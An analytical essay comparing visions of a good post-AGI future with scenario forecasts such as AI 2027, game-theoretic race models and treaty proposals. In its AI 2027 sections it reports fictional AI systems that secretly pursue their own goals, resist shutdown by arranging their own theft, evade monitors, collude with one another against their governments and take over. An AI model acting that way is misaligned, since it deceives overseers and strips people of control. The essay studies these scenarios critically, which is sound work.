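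The argument holds only if such weapons are possible and the systems make independent decisions. If every settlement used AI systems that reliably refused to run dangerous experiments, the risk would be far smaller. But somebody would have to make sure that every settlement, even those thousands of light years away, used these AI systems and never changed them. So if these weapons exist, lasting peace among fully independent powers is probably impossible, and the best available arrangement might be an authority that prevents such weapons and leaves everything else alone. Bostrom would count such an authority as a singleton.

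### Agreements in force in late 2026

At the end of 2026, American companies have the strongest AI models. The best models with openly downloadable weights are Chinese and some months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the top open model on one independent index on 3 December. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so they may be further ahead than public comparisons suggest. Open models still limit how far anyone can fall behind, because a country that can't train a leading model can download a slightly older one if it has enough chips to run it.

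On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could in principle look for hidden loyalties or for executives with too much access, but because the agreement is voluntary, a company could refuse to let them or leave the agreement if it falls behind.

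Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies at the frontier would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his rules a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

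How much a company loses by waiting depends on how fast AI capability grows. A rival that didn't wait would gain 12 to 19% on the company if capability doubled every year, but four- to eightfold if it doubled every month. If all American companies waited, their order would stay the same but their lead over China would shrink. Waiting 75 days before each of four successive models would set them back about ten months, which may be more than their whole lead over the best open models.

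Axios (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping its rules to its own advantage. Rules that only the richest companies can afford to follow could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and so concentrate power. Amodei's rules would apply to frontier companies, which reduces that danger for small companies but not for a newcomer trying to catch up. But a hidden loyalty would be easiest to install at a company free of all outside inspection. Exempting newcomers until their models reached a set level of capability would answer part of Sacks's objection without giving up inspection.

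Some state laws already bind companies. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that, from 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the law begins to apply. Such laws make it harder to hide a problem, but they don't limit how far ahead one company or country may get.

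International commitments are weaker still in space, where they would matter most. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is binding and forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as their territory, but MacAskill notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it, and any member can leave with a year's notice. The Artemis Accords, a more recent set of American-led agreements on exploring space, are not legally binding. American law already lets companies mine asteroids, and no treaty prevents a country or company from building a Dyson swarm.

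### An international project that could not rule alone

MacAskill has proposed that several countries build AGI together, partly so that no single country gains a decisive advantage. But the project itself might gain one. Forethought explains that the project's managers would have to decide whom the superintelligent system should obey, and the obvious choice would be the project's own board. If the system soon did almost all the world's work, the board would be something close to an unelected world government.

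Such a project therefore needs protection against its own leaders. MacAskill would balance power among the member countries, or include every country, and might let the project's governance expire, as the interim agreements of the satellite project Intelsat did. Under those agreements, the United States began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had. The United States could block these decisions but could not make them alone, which gave it a reason to join and gave the smaller members a reason to trust it.

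Voting rules would not stop a member from seizing the system if all the computers were on its soil. The project could spread its data centres across several countries and design the system to run only with the approval of, for example, any three of five host countries. No single country could then seize the system or shut it down. Three governments could still conspire, and a stolen copy could run on other chips without approval, so the members would also need strong security.

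The project's charter also needs careful terms for its expiry. If the charter lapsed and the host country kept the models, the host would gain from stalling renewal talks. If every member instead received a working copy, no member would gain sole control by letting the charter lapse. The world would then have several roughly equal powers, at least at first, and each would be free to start racing again.

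## How visions compare with scenarios and models of AI futures

Most published visions describe a settled society and skip the years before it. In those years AI would be improving fastest, few of the treaties the visions rely on would exist, and several governments and companies might still hope to win outright. The computer scientist David Duvenaud helped organise a workshop on societies after AGI in July 2025, where Carlsmith gave his talk on whether goodness can compete. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud says that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible course of events after AGI that would respect human interests. He hoped the workshop would make more people notice this, but worried it would suggest that experts had the situation under control.

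Trajectory analyses deal with the missing years directly. Their methods differ widely, and a result from one method can look much firmer than it is.

### What each method can establish

The broadest method sorts futures into classes. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Seth Baum and colleagues (2019) described four, in which civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes course because of radical new technology, or spreads into space. They argued that civilisation is unlikely to stay much as it is into the distant future. These classes cover almost every possible future, but they don't specify who would hold power. The radical technology class, for example, includes every vision of a good society after AGI as well as a permanent dictatorship run by AI.

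A detailed narrative includes names, dates and decisions, and working these out forces its writers to notice gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. But each added detail makes the story less likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story happening is then 0.8^10, or about 11%. With 20 such steps, the chance is about 1%.

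An outcome can be likely even when every story that leads to it is unlikely. If five incompatible stories each have an 11% chance and all end with a small group in control, that outcome has at least a 55% chance. But if the same writers based all five estimates on one doubtful assumption, an error in that assumption could make all five wrong.

Some writers therefore build a set of scenarios around a few uncertain variables. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Comparing them makes it easier to see what a particular assumption changes, but the ten endings are not equally likely.

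In war games and tabletop exercises, people play governments or companies and respond to one another's moves. The exercises can reveal an option that nobody had considered, or show how players behave when they have an hour to decide. They can't be used to estimate the probability of a war or a treaty, because the players know that nobody will die and the designers choose the starting position and the rules.

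Expert papers and workshops draw on more knowledge, but experts disagree even about the direction of some effects. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on the race between the United States and China. In one, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could stabilize relations between the powers, whereas many other writers want to slow the race to make it safer.

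Formal models have explicit assumptions, so readers can change one and see what happens. At the July 2025 workshop, Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to protect their citizens less. As Schaeffer (2025) summarised the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, a state's institutions affect both its people's welfare and its competitive strength, so competition can favour institutions that strengthen the state but treat its people harshly. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the argument was a platitude or clearly wrong. In the next talk, Liam Patell replied with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete.

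### Who holds power in *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed narrative is *AI 2027* (2025). Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered it much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and thought the leap from AI research engineers to systems better than humans at everything could plausibly happen five times slower or faster than in the story. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

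In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, an AI system that is better than any human at AI research and secretly works for its own ends. By October 2027, researchers have strong but circumstantial evidence that it is doing so. The story splits when a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

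In the race ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. Agent-5 gains power mainly by giving excellent advice. By mid-2028, the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and the systems meant to monitor it no longer work. Presidents and managers keep their titles, and most people are rich. In 2030, the AI system that replaced Agent-5 kills nearly everyone.

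In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and then builds AI systems that do what their makers intend. Meanwhile, the government forces five competing American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. A committee of 10 to 20 people then controls the AI systems. About half are technology executives and half are officials, including the president. Each member can read the others' conversations with the AI systems, which makes it harder for one to plot against the rest.

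In the slowdown ending, the committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement could last, because voters would eventually realise who held the real power and demand it back. The committee would then have to give up its control or use the AI systems to end democracy, probably for good. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible. They don't recommend this ending as a plan, and they warn that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

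### How the AI-enforced treaties turn out

Both endings include a treaty that resembles the million-year treaty. In each, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, to carry out an agreement between the two countries. New chips then replace the old ones in both countries.

*AI 2027* argues in an appendix that this could work without trust. Anyone who can align a superintelligence with a company's written rules could also align it with a treaty. A country that backed out halfway would have to fight its own converted machines as well as its rival's. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of strength and have converted 30% of their machines. A country that backs out then has 70 units against 130. The start of the process is more dangerous if one country is stronger. If it has twice its rival's strength, and strength simply adds up, it can back out and still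 outmatch its rival and all the converted machines combined until it has converted a quarter of its own.

In the slowdown ending, the two governments discuss a deal in December 2027. Their engineers believe they could verify one, but neither government is convinced and neither wants to appear to give in, so they do nothing. In July 2028, the Chinese system secretly tells the American one that it doesn't care about China. The two systems divide the resources of space roughly according to their power. They also write a public peace treaty whose enforcement will secretly enforce their private deal. The American system reports everything to the White House, while Chinese leaders hear only the public version. Two years later, AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese government, and countries begin to join a world government under obvious American control.

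In the race ending, the public is told that Consensus-1 wants both nations to flourish, but the two systems that designed it don't care about people. Consensus-1 is a real compromise between those systems and has no rival left, so nobody can stop it from killing humanity the following year.

Enforcement works in both endings, but representation fails because at least one government relies on a negotiator that is working against it. Inspecting Consensus-1 carefully might not have helped, since by then the inspectors would have needed the same AI systems to explain what they saw. If the story is right about this, governments need to sign the first such treaty while people can still check AI systems by methods they understand. In the slowdown ending, governments choose to do nothing at roughly that point.

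### Later scenarios

The race might have gone differently with more competitors. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. When Agent-4 expects to be shut down, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which then allies with China's leading AI system. Because neither trusts the other, they combine hundreds of thousands of copies of both into a single organisation in which each depends on the other. Agent-4 later leaks itself onto the internet and offers help to dozens of governments that fear American domination.

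In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, having more companies does not keep power divided. By one reader's account of the ending, a superintelligence again called Consensus-1 rules the Earth. It limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and the Chinese system to 50%, and leaves the rest for humans to share. This is close to a bargain with AI, except that a singleton enforces it.

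The AI Futures Project then wrote a scenario that it does recommend, *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, under which both countries regulate the most advanced AI together so that neither has to fear the other will cut corners. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly. Rodriguez and Cox explain that people would use the extra years to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, while keeping the process reversible.

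Plan A describes how to reach the future it envisions, so it partly answers Duvenaud's complaint. It also resembles the waypoint proposals, because it gives people more time before they make permanent choices. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* urges readers to ask whether politicians with other AI policies know where those policies will lead. But Plan A depends on the US and China reaching the kind of deal they fail to reach in *AI 2027*. Its supporters call it plausible enough to aim for, a much weaker claim than calling it likely.

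Governments may also have less time than Plan A allows. It assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if they did nothing. In its multipolar scenario, the AI Futures Project still called 2027 a top possibility for superhuman AI, though not its median forecast. If AI developed that quickly, the two governments would have to reach a deal much sooner than in Plan A.

### A race in which both sides choose sabotage

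Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s (RAND, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses it to model the AGI race between the United States and China. If the two countries choose only once, their economies grow most when both cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike, each of which makes the race less stable.

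The first result follows from the assumed payoffs. If each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, both will sabotage. Because these payoffs are assumed, the model can't show that the real race has them. Repeating the game may not prevent sabotage, because a country that lost the race for good could never retaliate.

In Root's last version, dangers that both countries share, such as misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems to others, can make cooperation possible. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each country 3, mutual sabotage gives each 1, and a lone saboteur gets 5 while its victim gets 0. Suppose that each saboteur also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would reduce each country's payoff by 20.

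| Risk of catastrophe that each saboteur adds | Best choice if the rival cooperates | Best choice if the rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Sabotage | Sabotage |
| 5% to 10% | Sabotage | Cooperate |
| More than 10% | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the middle row, each country wants to be the only saboteur, so both may refuse to cooperate and hope that the other gives way. Cooperation is safe only in the last row. Leaders act on the risk they perceive, so good evidence about the danger could change the outcome even if the danger stayed the same. That evidence would help most if both governments saw it.

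The model also depends on sabotage being practical. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a proposal to keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any country that tries to dominate AI, because its author doesn't find the threat credible. If sabotage usually failed, cooperation would be easier to sustain, but a country that broke a deal would be harder to stop.

### A model of institutions that forget how to decide

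Whereas Root's game is about rival governments, Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a loss of control within a government. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower but larger dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems that select news to attract attention would make this habit worse. Officials would leave more decisions to AI because it is faster, and people would gradually lose the skill to question those decisions.

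Let *C* be the human capacity to question and change what AI systems recommend, and *D* the share of decisions that people leave to AI. The main equation is

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − *δD* − *α*),

where *δ* is the yearly loss from delegation and *α* is a further loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets *δ* at 8% and *α* at 9%, based on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and forgotten skills. If people left every decision to AI, they would lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year. They would have 6% of it left after 15 years and 2% after 20. Sahoo's simulations put the point of no return within this period, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years for other values of *δ* and *α*.

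Sahoo considers the conclusion robust because every set of values leads to the same result, but the form of the equation guarantees that result if delegation continues. The number in brackets can never be more than 1, so capacity can only stay level or fall. In practice, universities train new officials, and governments sometimes rebuild departments they have run down. If such efforts restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 23% even with full delegation, instead of falling to zero. If they restored 17%, it would settle at half. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, but the equation as written cannot produce a recovery.

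As evidence, Sahoo cites American federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007. The percentages fit only if the total includes just prevention and emergency spending. The fall could still be real, but it happened before AI made many government decisions, and one country's budget can't establish the cause.

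The mechanism is plausible and testable. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long prevention experts stay in their jobs. Governments could also protect budgets for long-term work and reserve some important decisions for human deliberation. These measures matter most for a long period of reflection, since people might end it less able to choose than when they began.

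### The visions beside the trajectory analyses

Five of the rows below cover the main groups of visions. The last covers group minds, which could exist within several of them.

| Vision | Cooperation it assumes | Power it assumes | Shared cognition it assumes | What trajectory analyses suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation through abundance | Wealth and cheap bargaining make fighting a bad deal | Nobody can defeat all the others | None, because AI agents bargain for separate people | Powers may race or sabotage each other before the wealth arrives. |
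| Liberal pluralism | Communities agree to let people leave | Many communities, with a limited enforcer | Optional for those who choose it | Control of AI gathers in one committee or system, which would have to give it up. |
| Waypoints | Powers agree to put off permanent choices | Enough balance to stop an early grab | Left for later decision | Plan A offers a route but needs an early US–China deal. Human judgement may weaken during the wait. |
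| Bargains with AI | Strong AI systems keep promises to people | AI holds most of it, and people keep a protected share | None for people, though AI systems may merge | AI systems bargain well with one another, but people are often not a party. |
| Extrapolated preferences | People's predicted wishes agree enough to act on | One AI system acts for everyone, at least at first | The system models joint reflection without joining minds | A misaligned system could pass its tests, and a few people would choose its instructions. |
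| Group minds | Members know one another's intentions | Shared within the group, unclear outside it | Minds are linked or merged | AI systems link their minds long before people do. |

The first three visions need power to stay divided, but each detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project wrote as a forecast ends with a single dominant system or a small committee in control. Only Plan A, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, keeps power spread out, through a deal made before anyone has superintelligence. In both endings of *AI 2027*, abundance comes too late to help, because ordinary people have already lost control of the AI systems by the time they are rich. Supporters of divided power need to explain what protects it in the few years when a lead matters most, though these scenarios don't show that it is impossible.

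Visions and scenarios also differ greatly on who cooperates. In most visions, AI helps people reach and keep agreements. In the scenarios, the most successful cooperation is between AI systems, and people may be its victims. Enduring peace between AI systems would count as lasting cooperation, but not as a vision of a good human future.

Shared cognition widens this second mismatch. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, half a million copies of Agent-4 share a memory bank. The committee's first step towards regaining control is to lock the memory bank, which forces the copies to write to one another in English. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies contradict one another because they can no longer agree on a story. Supporters of group minds hope that direct access to one another's thoughts would end deception within a group, but in this scenario it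 also helps the group deceive outsiders.

### What scenario writers may miss

*AI 2027*, its multipolar sequel and Plan A all come from one small organisation, so their agreement is not independent evidence. CFG also exchanged ideas with the AI Futures Project while building its scenarios. The sequel deliberately keeps the original's dates and many of its other assumptions, which helps to test the two things it changes but does little to test the rest.

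Most of the world does very little in *AI 2027*. Africa, South America and the Middle East watch uneasily as they lose importance, and Europe calls for its own AI effort but lacks the means. American voters are angry for a while, then mostly calm down once they receive an income and good advice. Jedlička's objection to gradual scenarios, that people would fight back, applies here too. Other countries could also have more influence than the story gives them, since several control essential steps in making advanced chips.

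The fictional superintelligences also cooperate extremely well, settling their differences quickly and designing a successor that keeps its purpose. Existing models often fail to cooperate in simple games unless the rules reward it, and some drift from their goals over long tasks. Far more capable systems might do much better, but this is only an assumption in the stories. If the Chinese and American systems had distrusted each other's designs as much as their governments distrusted each other's promises, there might have been no treaty or secret deal.

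Writers may also find conflict easier to imagine than cooperation, because a false alarm makes a more dramatic story than a century of successful inspections. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) described many specific ways AI could start or worsen a war, including faulty attack warnings and weapons that make a first strike tempting. They found that researchers had not explored in depth how AI could support cooperation.

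The stories also cover too little time to test whether an arrangement would be permanent. *AI 2027* covers little after 2035 and has only a few paragraphs on whether the committee could keep its power indefinitely. A month-by-month account of events cannot show whether Consensus-1 would still follow its treaty after 10,000 years, because that depends on value drift and shared errors.

A widely read scenario can change what happens. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. If the scenario persuaded governments to sign an early treaty, its prediction that they would do nothing would prove wrong because people had taken it seriously.
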